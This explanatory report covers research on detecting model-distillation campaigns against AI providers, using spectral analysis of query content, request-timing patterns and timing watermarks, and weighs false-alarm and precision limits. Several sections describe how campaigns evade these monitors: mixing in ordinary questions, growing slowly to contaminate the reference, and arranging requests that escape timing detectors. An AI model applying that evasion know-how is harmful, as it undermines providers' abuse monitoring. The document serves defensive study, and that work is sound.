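|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Now B has 39% of the total, A and C have 29% each, D has 3% and E has nothing. The program takes the fewest accounts that together hold at least half, in this case B and either A or C. It names two of the three campaign accounts and nobody else. (Khilar's version also subtracts the week's average from every account before hollowing, so that a news event that affects everybody doesn't look like coordination. The example leaves this out.)

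Hollowing also explains why the method can detect a disguised account. Mixing ordinary questions with maths questions makes the account's numbers smaller, but they still lean towards maths.

Deleting the diagonal predates its use here. *An ℓp theory of PCA and spectral clustering* (2020) shows that without this step, a few noisy rows can dominate the top eigenvector. Deletion also discards information and introduces bias. *Heteroskedastic PCA* (2018) offers a more accurate alternative that re-estimates the diagonal entries from the rest of the matrix. Khilar uses deletion, which is simpler.

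The program still has to decide whether the group it found is unusual enough for an alarm. It pools the group's queries and calculates

score = log *S*(long waves) − log *S*(short waves)

where *S* is the concentration measure from before. A high score means that the accounts concentrate on a subject without sending near-copies. Khilar chose this score in the belief that distillation datasets have their duplicates removed while honest groups repeat themselves. Later tests contradicted that explanation, since adding exact repeats to a campaign reduced detection only from 79% to 73%. The score works mainly because its threshold stays valid from week to week.

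Setting the alarm thresholds was the hardest part. When Khilar set them once on early weeks to allow 1% false alarms, they fired on 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign. Shuffling accounts between weeks to simulate normal traffic also failed, because it breaks up the classes, teams and trends that should not trigger an alarm. Khilar succeeded by running the whole calculation on complete past weeks, comparing each with the four weeks before it, and setting the threshold at the level that only 1% of the past scores exceeded.

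### Results on weeks the method had not seen

Khilar tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, treating each hashed IP address as an account. The development data contained about a million user messages from 98,331 addresses between April 2023 and April 2024, and Khilar used the last 24 weeks for testing. Khilar kept changing the design after seeing results on those weeks, which tends to make results look better than they are. Khilar therefore ran the final version once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks from May to September 2024.

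Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts, which replaced honest ones and together sent about 1,640 queries a week. An alarm counted as a detection only if the same window set off no alarm without the campaign. The results below are for the 17 later weeks, with windows of 64 to 252 accounts. The false-alarm rate is the share of campaign-free windows that the detector flagged.

| Windows with | Plain matrix | Hollowed matrix | Hollowed matrix, up to 20 groups |
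|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| A campaign of generated maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same campaign, half ordinary questions | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| A campaign designed to be least detectable | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| An honest maths benchmark, run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| An honest maths benchmark, run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

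Only the hollowed method with a single group caught the mixed campaign. Its detection rate was 50% to 57% over three random versions of the campaign, rose to 89% with a different embedding model, and reached 96% when Khilar tested each week's whole population at once. The rate was 44% to 48% on the development weeks, so the design does not seem overfitted to them.

The false-alarm rate is less certain because the alarms fell in only two or three of the 17 weeks. For comparison, Khilar also ran the maximum mean discrepancy test on the development weeks. It flagged 11.6% of the campaign-free windows, against 0.3% on the simpler traffic in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

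The high detection rates apply to campaigns with a narrow subject. On the development weeks, the plain-matrix version caught 93% of maths campaigns and 62% of programming campaigns, but only 1% of campaigns that used Alpaca, a broad set of instructions. When a campaign samples everything a model can do, its questions hardly shift towards any one subject.

An alarm identifies only some of a campaign's accounts. On the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts flagged by the plain-matrix version were colluding, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. The hollowed version flagged about half of the campaign's accounts on the later weeks. The flagged accounts are enough for an analyst to start from, but banning only those would leave much of the campaign running.

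Khilar recorded predictions before each experiment and published all 184 of them, including the 74 that failed. No outside timestamp shows when Khilar wrote the predictions, but the number of published failures makes selective reporting less likely.

### When the campaign is a small part of the traffic

The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in most of these windows, but they would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 customers. Khilar tested smaller shares by combining accounts from different weeks into larger populations while keeping the campaign the same size.

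| Accounts | Colluding | Plain matrix | Hollowed matrix | Hollowed matrix, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% |

The score Khilar calculated for the campaign's 50 accounts exceeded the threshold at every population size. But groups of honest users had come to dominate the top eigenvector, so the program examined the wrong accounts. It found the campaign again when it checked up to 20 eigenvectors instead of one.

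The last column relies on thresholds that a provider could not set, because they were taken from the test data itself. With thresholds that a provider could set, examining up to 20 groups gave false alarms in at least 5% of windows, and in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts it caught only 3% to 10% of the campaigns that mixed in ordinary questions. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and powerful. Detection may be harder still in real populations, because the test populations combined accounts from different weeks, which removes most of the honest coordination within a week.

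In the earlier example of 20,000 accounts among 10 million, the colluding share was 0.2%. Randomly dividing the population into small windows does not help, because it scatters the colluding accounts. Khilar tried this with one colluding account in each window, and every detector failed in all 352 tests.

The method does much better if the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts. Khilar assumed that payment or network records had identified 30% of them, and added the 50 accounts most similar in direction to these in the hollowed matrix. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, this recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. Khilar also assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and again took thresholds from the test data, so recovery would be lower in practice. Even so, extending an existing cluster looks like a more realistic use for the method than searching millions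 of accounts from scratch.

### Why honest groups set the limit

Khilar traces most of these results to a single argument about benign coordination:

1. Honest customers form coordinated groups too, such as classes, teams and companies with a shared script.
2. A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group will therefore find one in any week, with or without a campaign.
3. To keep false alarms to a share *α* of clean weeks, the provider has to set the threshold so high that the most distinctive honest group exceeds it only in that share of weeks.
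4. The monitor therefore detects a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than that.

Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. Research on social media supports the second step. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) examined 26 labelled datasets of influence operations and found that an analyst could almost always extract a group of accounts whose coordination was statistically significant. The strength of that coordination was a poor indicator of whether the group was the actual operation.

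Khilar concedes that the last two steps come close to restating what a threshold is, but they are still useful because a provider can measure the barrier on its own traffic without having seen a campaign. One indicator compares the top eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix, which measures how strongly the leading group moves together, with its value after shuffling queries between accounts. In real weeks, the eigenvalue was 1.14 times the shuffled value in the development period and 2.22 times in the later period. Honest coordination had clearly risen, so a provider needs to keep measuring it.

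A stronger result follows when an honest group behaves exactly like the campaign. Let *π* be the chance that such a group appears in a given week. Its queries must have the same joint probability distribution as the campaign's and be independent of everyone else's. A week with the campaign then looks the same as a clean week in which the honest group appears, and any test will raise alarms equally often in both. The chance of an alarm in a campaign week is the test's power, so

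*α* ≥ chance of an alarm in a clean week ≥ *π* × power

and therefore

power ≤ *α*/*π*

If the provider allows false alarms in 1% of weeks and a matching honest group appears in 20% of weeks, no test of the queries can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time. If the honest group appears in 1% of weeks or fewer, the bound is 100% or more and so places no limit on detection.

The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether an honest group really matches on every recorded feature. If even one differs, the bound does not apply. A provider can also reduce *π* by setting aside groups it has already identified as honest.

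Before a homework deadline, hundreds of students send the same questions on one subject in one week, while a collector wants different ones. The two groups don't match, so the bound doesn't apply. The class can still hide a campaign that runs in the same week by occupying the top eigenvector. Khilar simulated users of an image classifier, including honest groups of ten accounts that sent half their queries about one narrow subject. These groups had concentrations of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the campaigns, and one such group was enough to prevent detection in windows of 100 accounts. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found false alarms with a similar cause on Twitter, when honest communities reacted to events in the news.

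A company that benchmarks a model from ten accounts comes much closer to a match, because it may send the same kind of public maths problems as a distiller. In Khilar's tests, such a company set off the hollowed detector in every window from the later weeks. If some customer does this in half of all weeks, and its queries match a campaign's, the bound allows at most 2% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates in the table come from consumer chats, where large benchmark runs are probably rarer than among companies that use an API, so a provider should expect more of these alarms than in the table. It can resolve many of them with other records, for instance if the ten accounts share a bill, but the text alone is unlikely to be enough. Research on social media has also had only limited success in telling harmless from harmful coordination, according to *Coordinated Inauthentic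 Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025).

A relay is the worst case because ordinary users write its requests. If a relay's accounts have the same mix of questions as other customers' accounts, a matching honest group is present every week and *π* is 1. The power of any test then cannot exceed *α*, so the test catches the relay no more often than it raises false alarms.

It is an open question whether real relays match this well. A relay that sends several people's conversations through the same account, or forwards only the most valuable requests, may produce accounts that look unlike any single person's. Khilar did not simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important experiment still to do. The proof also covers only what customers ask, so it does not rule out finding a relay through its payments, network addresses or timing.

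### When a campaign becomes part of the reference

Khilar measured how much harm an undetected campaign does once it has become part of the reference, using campaigns that increased steadily over the eight weeks that the detectors used for calibration. On the later weeks, detection fell as follows:

| Detector | Campaign starts suddenly | Campaign grows over eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix, thresholds from all past weeks | 80% | 2% |
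| Plain matrix, thresholds from the last eight weeks | 79% | 32% |
| Hollowed matrix | 98% | 32% |
| Hollowed matrix, up to 20 groups | 89% | 0% |

The slow campaign shifts the four-week reference towards its own subject, so its accounts appear to lean less towards it. It also raises the past scores from which the provider calculates the threshold, which can raise the threshold itself. A long history offers little protection because only the top 1% of past scores exceed the threshold. In a 31-week history, one contaminated week supplies about 3% of the scores, enough to set the threshold by itself.

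Liu and colleagues found a different failure when they added attack queries to the reference for their test. With 1% contamination, the false-alarm rate stayed at 1.1%, but the share of windows caught at the lowest dose of attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the test flagged 62.7% of honest windows and caught only 0.3% of those that contained 5% attack queries, because the latter matched the contaminated reference better. A provider would notice so many false alarms. Khilar's detectors instead raised fewer alarms, which a provider could easily mistake for a lack of attacks.

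Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the reference and the calibration weeks alongside the ones that update, and checking how the thresholds drift. On the development weeks, gradual growth cut detection from 95% to 12%. A reference frozen from early weeks raised it only to 44% and produced false alarms in 5.2% of windows. Automatically comparing scores against the old and new references caught just 3% of the slow campaigns. Honest traffic also changes, so the provider has to replace the frozen copy from time to time, preferably with traffic from customers it has good reason to trust.

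### What staying hidden costs

A campaign that avoids detection may collect less useful answers. To measure this, Khilar trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of 400 school maths problems.

Training on 3,000 queries from the easily detected maths campaign raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points. Replacing half of the queries with ordinary questions reduced the gain to 7.6 points, because the model learned no maths from the ordinary questions. Among the campaigns that escaped every detector, the most successful produced a gain of 4.4 points, 42% of the gain from the easily detected campaign, and another produced a gain of 2.2 points.

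Liu and colleagues observed a similar drawback in a different task. When they chose attack queries that were harder to detect, the copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Their test still caught every window in which those queries made up a tenth or more of the traffic.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a cost. Suppose a share *p* of ordinary queries already falls within the subject that an actor wants to learn about. Against an ideal monitor that knows which accounts to watch, the number of extra queries on that subject that the actor can send without detection is about

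√(2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/*α*))

where *n* is the total number of queries. In WildChat *p* was 1.48% for maths. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, and with *α* at 1%, the formula gives about 51 extra queries out of nearly 20,000. No real monitor knows in advance which accounts to watch, so in practice an actor has more room than this.

The 42% figure is weakly supported because it comes from one very small model, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign, with answers taken from existing datasets instead of a live model. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 of the 400 problems. An actor with better resources than Khilar's experiment had might lose less.

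Mixing in ordinary queries also caused no loss of learning when the student model already had the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a somewhat larger model that started at about 34%, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths queries and no more from 900. It did equally well when half the queries were ordinary. Khilar suggests that it was only learning the expected format of the answers. The labs that Anthropic accused train far more capable models than either of these, and Khilar's results don't show which of the two cases they resemble. A relay avoids the loss in another way, because its users keep supplying questions that are both useful and genuine.

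Operators keep whatever their campaign collected before it was detected. The hollowed detector caught the maths campaign in its first week, but by then the student could have gained 8.8 points. At their peak rate, Alibaba's accounts would have collected about 20 million exchanges during a week's delay in detection.

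## Finding accounts driven by the same software from request timing

Even when a campaign's questions look like those of other users, its accounts may share the program that sends them. Part of that program, the dispatcher, decides which key each request uses. Khilar's second preprint (November 2026) tests whether a provider can recognise a dispatcher from when requests start and answers end.

Anthropic suspected load balancing in the DeepSeek case but also called the traffic "synchronized", which is strictly speaking a different pattern. Synchronized accounts, like the ones SynchroTrap found on Facebook, are busy at the same moments, while accounts that divide up one workload tend to be busy at different moments. Anthropic has not published the timestamps, so outsiders can't tell which pattern it saw. Most of Khilar's tests are for accounts that divide up a workload.

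### Why shared keys take turns

Most scripts that collect answers run in a closed loop. Each worker (one of several copies of the script running in parallel) sends a request, waits for the whole answer, saves it and sends the next request. Eight workers therefore never have more than eight requests in progress, even if they share 40 keys. When an answer on one key finishes, that key goes idle, and a moment later the same worker sends a request on another key.

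The number of busy keys varies much more among forty unrelated customers, because they don't balance each other in this way. Several may start at once, or all may stop for lunch.

Khilar measures the difference with the occupancy ratio. Let *X*ᵢ be the number of requests in progress on key *i* at a given moment, and let *N* be the total for all the keys in a group. Then

*R* = Var(*N*) / (Var(*X*₁) + Var(*X*₂) + … + Var(*X*ₘ))

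where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates over time, and *m* is the number of keys. If the keys are independent, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and *R* is 1. If the keys take turns, their ups and downs partly cancel and *R* is below 1. If they tend to be busy together, *R* is above 1.

Suppose that each of the eight workers is busy 80% of the time and sends every request on a random key.

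1. The number of busy workers has a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28.
2. Each worker is using any particular key 0.8/40 = 2% of the time, so the variance for one key is 8 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.157.
3. The variances of all 40 keys add up to about 6.27.
4. *R* is 1.28/6.27, or about 0.2.

The total typically stays within about 1.1 requests of its average of 6.4. If 40 independent keys each fluctuated as much as these do, the typical deviation would be 2.5.

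The number of workers cancels out of the calculation. If each worker is busy a share *p* of the time,

*R* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/*m*)

The ratio therefore depends mostly on how busy the workers are. If they were busy only 30% of the time, the ratio would be about 0.7, which is harder to tell from 1.

Honest customers in one country also start and stop work at similar hours, which raises *R*. To remove such slow changes, Khilar splits the record into short blocks, for example 20 seconds long, and subtracts each block's average before calculating the ratio.

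### The pattern left by rotation

A low *R* shows that the keys share workers but does not show how the program chooses between them. A common method is round-robin rotation, which sends the first request on key 1, the second on key 2, and so on, returning to key 1 after the last key. Users of open-source AI clients have asked for this feature to avoid hitting request limits, so rotation by itself is not a sign of misuse.

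Suppose the eight workers rotate through the 40 keys, each answer takes 3.2 seconds, and each worker pauses for 0.8 seconds before its next request. The group then sends two requests a second and gets through the list in 20 seconds. Each key is busy 16% of the time. Neighbouring keys start half a second apart, so they are busy together for 2.7 of every 20 seconds, or 13.5% of the time. Independent keys would overlap only 0.16², or about 2.6%, of the time. The correlation between neighbours is

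(0.135 − 0.0256) / (0.16 × 0.84) ≈ 0.81

The same calculation for keys further apart gives these values:

| Places apart on the list | Time busy together | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 8.5% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0% | −0.19 |

At any moment about six neighbouring keys are busy, and this block moves one place along the list every half second. The provider doesn't know the list's order but can recover it from the matrix of correlations between all pairs of keys. The two leading eigenvectors together give each key an angle, which is its position on the ring. An investigator who knows the order could predict which key the campaign will use next after a ban.

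All the inputs to this calculation come from the group's own records, so Khilar didn't have to fit any parameters. In a live test, the predicted correlations typically differed from the measured ones by only 0.015 to 0.020.

Other dispatchers leave different traces. If each worker goes through the list of keys separately, a request on the next key usually follows the end of an answer on the previous one, so each key tends to be followed by the same other key. Software that changes keys after a refusal stood out in Khilar's tests because a request on another key in the same group started within 0.3 seconds of the refusal far more often than usual, by 20 to 55 standard deviations.

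Timing also gives an estimate of how many workers are behind a group:

workers = requests per second × (average answer time + average pause)

In the example this is 2 × (3.2 + 0.8) = 8. The provider can read the request rate and the answer time from its records, but it has to infer the pause from the extra requests that start shortly after answers end. For workers that were always busy and paused regularly, the estimate was usually within 0.4 of the true number. It was less accurate for irregular workers, and was 9.1 for one group of eight. It was also above nine for a group of six that sent every request on two keys at once.

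### From a test server to real traffic

Khilar first tried these methods on a private server running a small language model on one graphics chip. The server handled requests from simulated people, legitimate batch jobs, and groups of keys that used different dispatchers. Some of the dispatchers were built with LiteLLM, a widely used program for routing requests. One group of keys represented a legitimate company with four workers and ten keys.

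A program with thresholds fixed in advance classified 12 groups by the type of dispatcher, if any, behind each. It classified all 12 correctly when the server was quiet, and 11 correctly when Khilar limited the server's memory until it kept interrupting requests. A third run used two copies of the model, a quota of 15 requests a minute for each key, and five dispatchers new to the program, all of which it flagged.

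An overloaded server could distort the results of these tests because it slows everyone's answers at the same time. Unrelated keys then look busy together, which raises *R*, but this can't create false turn-taking. With two copies of the model sharing the load, random groups of 40 simulated people still had an average *R* of 1.00.

Real traffic was harder to find, since the test needs both start and end times. WildChat, the collection Khilar used to test content monitoring, does not record when users sent their messages. Khilar had to estimate those times, so its results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on complete records.

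A better source is the log released in August with *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026). It covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of Chutes, an AI hosting platform that runs thousands of mostly open models. For each request, it gives the start and completion times, the model, and an anonymous account number, but no text.

Khilar took three separate hours from this log, together containing about 2.2 million requests. Khilar developed the code on the first hour, then froze it and ran it once on each of the other two. The log contains no known campaign, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups to each hour, using answer times from the real traffic. The log also has no keys, so Khilar used accounts instead.

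The program classified 10 of the 11 simulated groups correctly in every hour. After Khilar recalculated what counts as a normal *R* for each hour, it left at least 96% of random groups of real accounts unflagged. The threshold for the rotation test worked less well on the two held-out hours. Khilar had predicted that it would flag at most 1% of random groups, but among busier accounts it flagged none in one hour and 4% in the other. As with content monitoring, a provider would have to set the threshold from its own past traffic.

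Across the experiments, 52 of Khilar's 68 advance predictions held. This total is a rough measure because some predictions were much easier than others. For example, two held mainly because Khilar predicted that a search would find almost nothing within an hour, and it found nothing. For the Chutes study, Khilar recorded a cryptographic hash of the predictions before downloading the data, so that any later change would be detectable.

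### Extending a list of known accounts

The most successful use of timing starts from a seed, a few accounts that another alarm has already named. The alarm might come from their content or from a shared payment card. Khilar's program scores every other active account in three ways:

- whether it tends to be busy when the seed accounts are idle
- whether its requests tend to start within a second of the end of a seed account's answer, or the reverse
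- whether it tends to be busy at the same moments as the seed accounts.

The right score depends on the dispatcher, which the provider doesn't know. To choose a score, the program leaves out each seed account in turn and checks which score ranks that account highest among the other accounts. It therefore needs no examples of earlier campaigns.

Khilar measured the rankings by AUC, the chance that a random account from the campaign ranks above a random unrelated one. The results below are from the server with two copies of the model and 742 keys, after 20 minutes and with a fifth of each group as the seed. In one phase the server sent each request to the less busy copy, and in the other it sent all of a key's requests to the same copy.

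| Group | AUC, requests sent to the less busy copy | AUC, each key on one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random key for each request | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Key determined by the task's ID | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Each request on two keys, first answer kept | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Legitimate company, random key for each request | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same four types of group had AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00 among the 1,611 to 3,069 accounts active in each hour of the Chutes log. Other types did worse on the test server, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.81, and one group in an earlier run could not be extended. Groups that rotate through a shared list had an AUC of only 0.72, because a key's activity is related mainly to that of its neighbours on the list.

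A high AUC can still leave many innocent accounts near the top of a ranking. In one run with 703 keys, the group with randomly chosen keys had an AUC of 0.97, which means that on average 3% of the unrelated keys, or about 20, ranked above a campaign key. With 100,000 unrelated keys, the same AUC would put about 3,000 above it. When Khilar took as many keys from the top of the ranking as the group contained, with the same seed size, 72% belonged to the group. That share would probably be lower at a larger provider unless it first narrowed the candidates, for example to accounts that use the same model heavily.

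The AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of the seed accounts did not belong to the group.

The method's speed is a stronger point in its favour. Khilar, citing Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), says that Anthropic's classifiers often ban accounts within two hours of their joining a campaign. A ranking that takes 20 minutes could therefore identify other accounts before the first ban warns the operator. It could also find keys the operator bought or stole separately, even if they share no payment or registration details with the seed.

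### Searching without a seed

If a campaign never triggers another alarm, the provider has no seed. It can instead calculate the correlations between all active accounts and search the resulting matrix for the moving block that rotation produces. As in the search for groups with similar questions, Khilar first hollows the matrix and removes any site-wide movement.

Chance correlations make this much harder as the number of accounts grows. Khilar estimates that the search needs records covering a time of at least

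*T* = *κ*²*nτ*/*θ*²

where *n* is the number of accounts and *θ* is the strength of the rotation pattern, measured by its leading eigenvalue. The time *τ* is roughly how long an account's activity stays correlated with itself, and *κ* is a correction that Khilar measured by experiment. Twice as many accounts take twice as long to search, while a pattern twice as strong takes a quarter of the time.

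On the test servers, the search usually recovered a whole rotating group without including any simulated people. On Chutes, it failed to find the added rotating group among all the accounts in any of the three hours. The added groups sent few requests, and their patterns had a strength of only about 2.7, while Khilar's formula requires about 6.7 to find a group among 3,000 accounts within an hour.

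In the first hour, the search did find a group of 46 real accounts that Khilar had not added. Each had completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If the requests had been distributed among the accounts at random, the counts would typically have differed from their average by about 14, and a spread this narrow would almost never have occurred. A program that rotates through a list gives each account nearly the same number of requests. The counts are separate evidence from the timing pattern, which Khilar's program attributed to a relay with round-robin rotation.

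Khilar found a second relay only by going back to the third hour after the planned test and searching just the 867 busier accounts. It had 56 accounts, each with between 167 and 175 completed requests. Using the value of *κ* measured in the first hour, Khilar then compared the formula with how long each search had actually needed:

| Relay | Accounts searched | Predicted time | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
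| 46 accounts | 891 busier accounts | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 46 accounts | all 3,014 | 59 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 56 accounts | 867 busier accounts | 29 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 56 accounts | all 3,069 | 102 minutes | not found within the hour |

Two relays are too few for a strong test, but the formula did better with this value than with the value from simulation, which would have been wrong in three of the four cases.

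The difference matters for larger providers. Khilar estimates that finding a strong pattern takes 3.4 hours of records for 100,000 accounts and about 34 hours for a million, using values of *κ* and *τ* from the test server. On Chutes, *κ* was 3.2 instead of 1.9 and *τ* was 5.3 seconds instead of 1.56. With those values, a pattern as strong as the 46-account relay's would take about 33 hours to find among 100,000 accounts and about two weeks among a million. Detection would work only if the operator kept using the same accounts all that time.

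Real customers also resemble the simulated people less than the early tests assumed. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of all repeat requests from one user to one model came within a tenth of a second of the previous request, which suggests that software sent many of them. On Chutes, some accounts belonging to the platform's largest users finished a request every few milliseconds. Khilar tried another search method, which links two accounts if one often starts a request just after the other finishes one, but it connected unrelated customers through these accounts.

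Nobody has said who was behind the two relays. Nixon and colleagues noticed many users of one popular model becoming active at similar times, and suggested that related accounts might be spreading requests to stay under the platform's limits. Khilar doesn't claim that any of the groups was abusive, and notes that sharing accounts like this may be legitimate on an open platform. Another group in the third hour had 16 accounts, each using a different model, and every account completed exactly 273 requests at the same moments as the others. It was probably a benchmark that sent every question to 16 models at once.

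### Delaying answers to test a link

Besides observing request timing, the provider can run an experiment that Khilar calls a timing watermark. The server secretly picks about half of its answers at random and holds back the end of each by 150 milliseconds. A closed-loop worker can't send its next request until the answer ends, so that request will also be late, even if it goes out on another key. The delay won't affect when unrelated customers send their requests.

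For each answer, the provider measures the time from when the model finishes, before any added delay, to when requests on other keys start. It then compares the average for heads with the average for tails. If 60% of the requests that start in the next second come from the same workers, the expected difference is 0.6 × 150 = 90 milliseconds. Random variation can easily hide this difference in a single pair of requests, but the variation averages out over many answers.

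To check whether chance could explain a difference, the provider uses a computer to randomly reassign the heads and tails many times, recalculating the difference each time. The *p*-value is the share of reassignments that produce a difference at least as large as the original. Because the provider made the original choices at random, this calculation is exact and requires no assumptions about how customers normally behave. This is the test's main advantage over the passive methods, whose thresholds depend on past traffic.

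In two live runs, the delay showed up on other keys in all four groups that regularly moved work between keys, by 12.6 to 17.6 standard deviations. Khilar also split each of these groups in half and found a link between the halves every time. None of the 50 groups of simulated people in each run had a *p*-value below 0.01. One group of relay accounts showed an apparent link in the first run, even though its requests didn't depend on earlier answers. The link did not recur, and Khilar treats it as unexplained.

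When Khilar applied the test to everyone, it added an average of 76 milliseconds per answer, about half the full 150-millisecond delay, as expected with a fair coin. On the overloaded server, the median answer time rose from 5.69 to 5.76 seconds. People reading a chat would hardly notice the delay, because nearly all the text is already on their screen, but software that needs the complete answer waits the full 150 milliseconds whenever the coin lands on heads.

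When the end of an answer was held back, a client could detect this perfectly from the gap before it. Spreading the delay over the whole answer added about 1.5 milliseconds to each token and made each choice almost undetectable (AUC 0.55). Neither version reliably linked groups whose workers paused irregularly, but the passive test for rotation still detected them.

Khilar recommends delaying answers only on keys already under suspicion. The provider should choose those keys from earlier records, before making the random choices, so that the *p*-value remains exact. Some of the affected customers will still be innocent, because the test is meant to check links that other methods have only suggested.

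### Shared software is not evidence of misuse

The legitimate company was the easiest group to extend from a seed, with an AUC of 1.00, and Khilar's program classified it the same way as a campaign that chooses keys at random. The active test also linked its keys. None of these results is an error, since one program was driving all ten keys. Billing records would be enough to resolve this case, but not one in which the accounts are billed separately.

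Starting from a seed doesn't solve this problem. If a content alarm wrongly flags three of a company's accounts, timing may lead the provider to the company's other accounts. Khilar therefore advises starting only from alarms about extraction, and using the results to guide an investigation rather than to ban accounts automatically.

Other campaigns leave no usable trace in request timing. When the activity on each key is independent of the activity on the others, the records can have the same statistical distribution as those of separate customers running honest batch jobs. As with content monitoring, no timing test can then catch the campaign at a higher rate than it flags those customers. This includes the active test, because no key's requests depend on when another key's answers end. A relay can be just as hard to detect, since independent people decide when to send the requests. The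 two relays on Chutes were detectable only because of how their software assigned requests to accounts.

Khilar also simulated an actor who knew about every detector and could choose how to send requests, and some arrangements of requests escaped all the detectors. How much these arrangements slowed the actor depended on limits that the provider controls. With generous quotas, they barely slowed the actor. When each key had a tight quota and the actor could run only a few requests at once, the fastest arrangement that escaped ran at 55% to 61% of the speed of ordinary rotation. With the same quota but more simultaneous requests, it ran at 83% to 87%. Quotas and limits on simultaneous requests therefore help timing analysis by slowing actors who evade it, even when the limits are too loose to stop a campaign on their own.

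Timing can still catch some campaigns that content analysis misses. Khilar's earlier monitor caught the campaign designed to have the least conspicuous questions only 4% of the time. If such a campaign rotated through a shared list of keys, it would have the same timing as a campaign asking only maths questions. Khilar infers this from two separate sets of experiments and has not run both monitors on one real campaign. Khilar also wrote every campaign in the timing experiments, so it is unknown how many real operators use software that these tests would detect.

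## From a statistical alarm to action

Detectors produce scores and lists of suspicious accounts. Before a provider suspends the accounts on a list, it needs to know what share of them are innocent. It can't work this out from the false-alarm rate alone, because the share also depends on how many campaign accounts there are to find.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, about the number that Anthropic reported in February. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. The second row below repeats the calculation with 1,000 fraudulent accounts. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent.

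| Fraudulent accounts | Caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 21,600 | 9,976 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. A provider can't be sure which row describes its situation, because it doesn't know how many fraudulent accounts it has missed.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, a system writes a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20 and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false.

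To reach a precision of 99%, the AI provider's detector could wrongly flag at most one innocent account in 46,000 in the first case, and one in 1.1 million in the second. Even showing that a detector is this accurate is hard. If a test produces no false alarms in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Khilar's timing search selected none of the simulated people in 2,000 observations, which puts the upper limit at 0.15%, or 150 false alarms among 100,000 accounts.

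The trials also have to be independent. In Khilar's content experiments, one detector raised no false alarms in 960 windows of traffic, but those windows came from only 24 weeks. Windows from the same week are affected by the same news and homework deadlines, so Khilar counted weeks instead of windows. This raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate from 0.3% to about 12%.

Running a detector repeatedly adds false alarms. If it flagged a different random 0.1% of innocent accounts every day, it would flag about 295,000 of them at least once in a month.

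A second check can help a great deal if its errors have different causes. Suppose the provider acts only when two detectors, each as good as the one above, both flag an account. If their errors are independent, they catch 810 of the 1,000 fraudulent accounts and wrongly flag about 10 innocent ones, so precision rises from 8% to 99%. But if a tenth of the innocent accounts flagged by the first detector also set off the second, about 1,000 innocent accounts remain and precision is only 45%. This could easily happen if both detectors use the text of requests, since a company that benchmarks models would likely set off both. A detector based on payment records is more likely to make different errors.

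### Alarms about groups

For detectors that flag whole groups, the provider has to count groups instead of accounts. If *c* campaigns and *b* legitimate groups look the same to a detector, and it flags all of them, then

precision = *c*/(*c* + *b*)

If one legitimate group is flagged for every campaign, precision is 50%. If ten are flagged, precision falls to 9%, and analysts have to review 11 groups for each campaign they find.

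Only groups that the provider can't already explain count towards *b*. This excludes a company's keys that share one bill, but includes separately billed accounts behind a reseller. Khilar estimates from the Chutes log that an open platform has about one group of rotating accounts per hour for every few thousand active accounts. If that rate held, a provider with 100,000 active accounts would find about 30 an hour. The estimate is rough, because it comes from three hours of traffic and some of the groups counted may not have been innocent. Khilar expects fewer groups at providers that tie accounts to verified identities.

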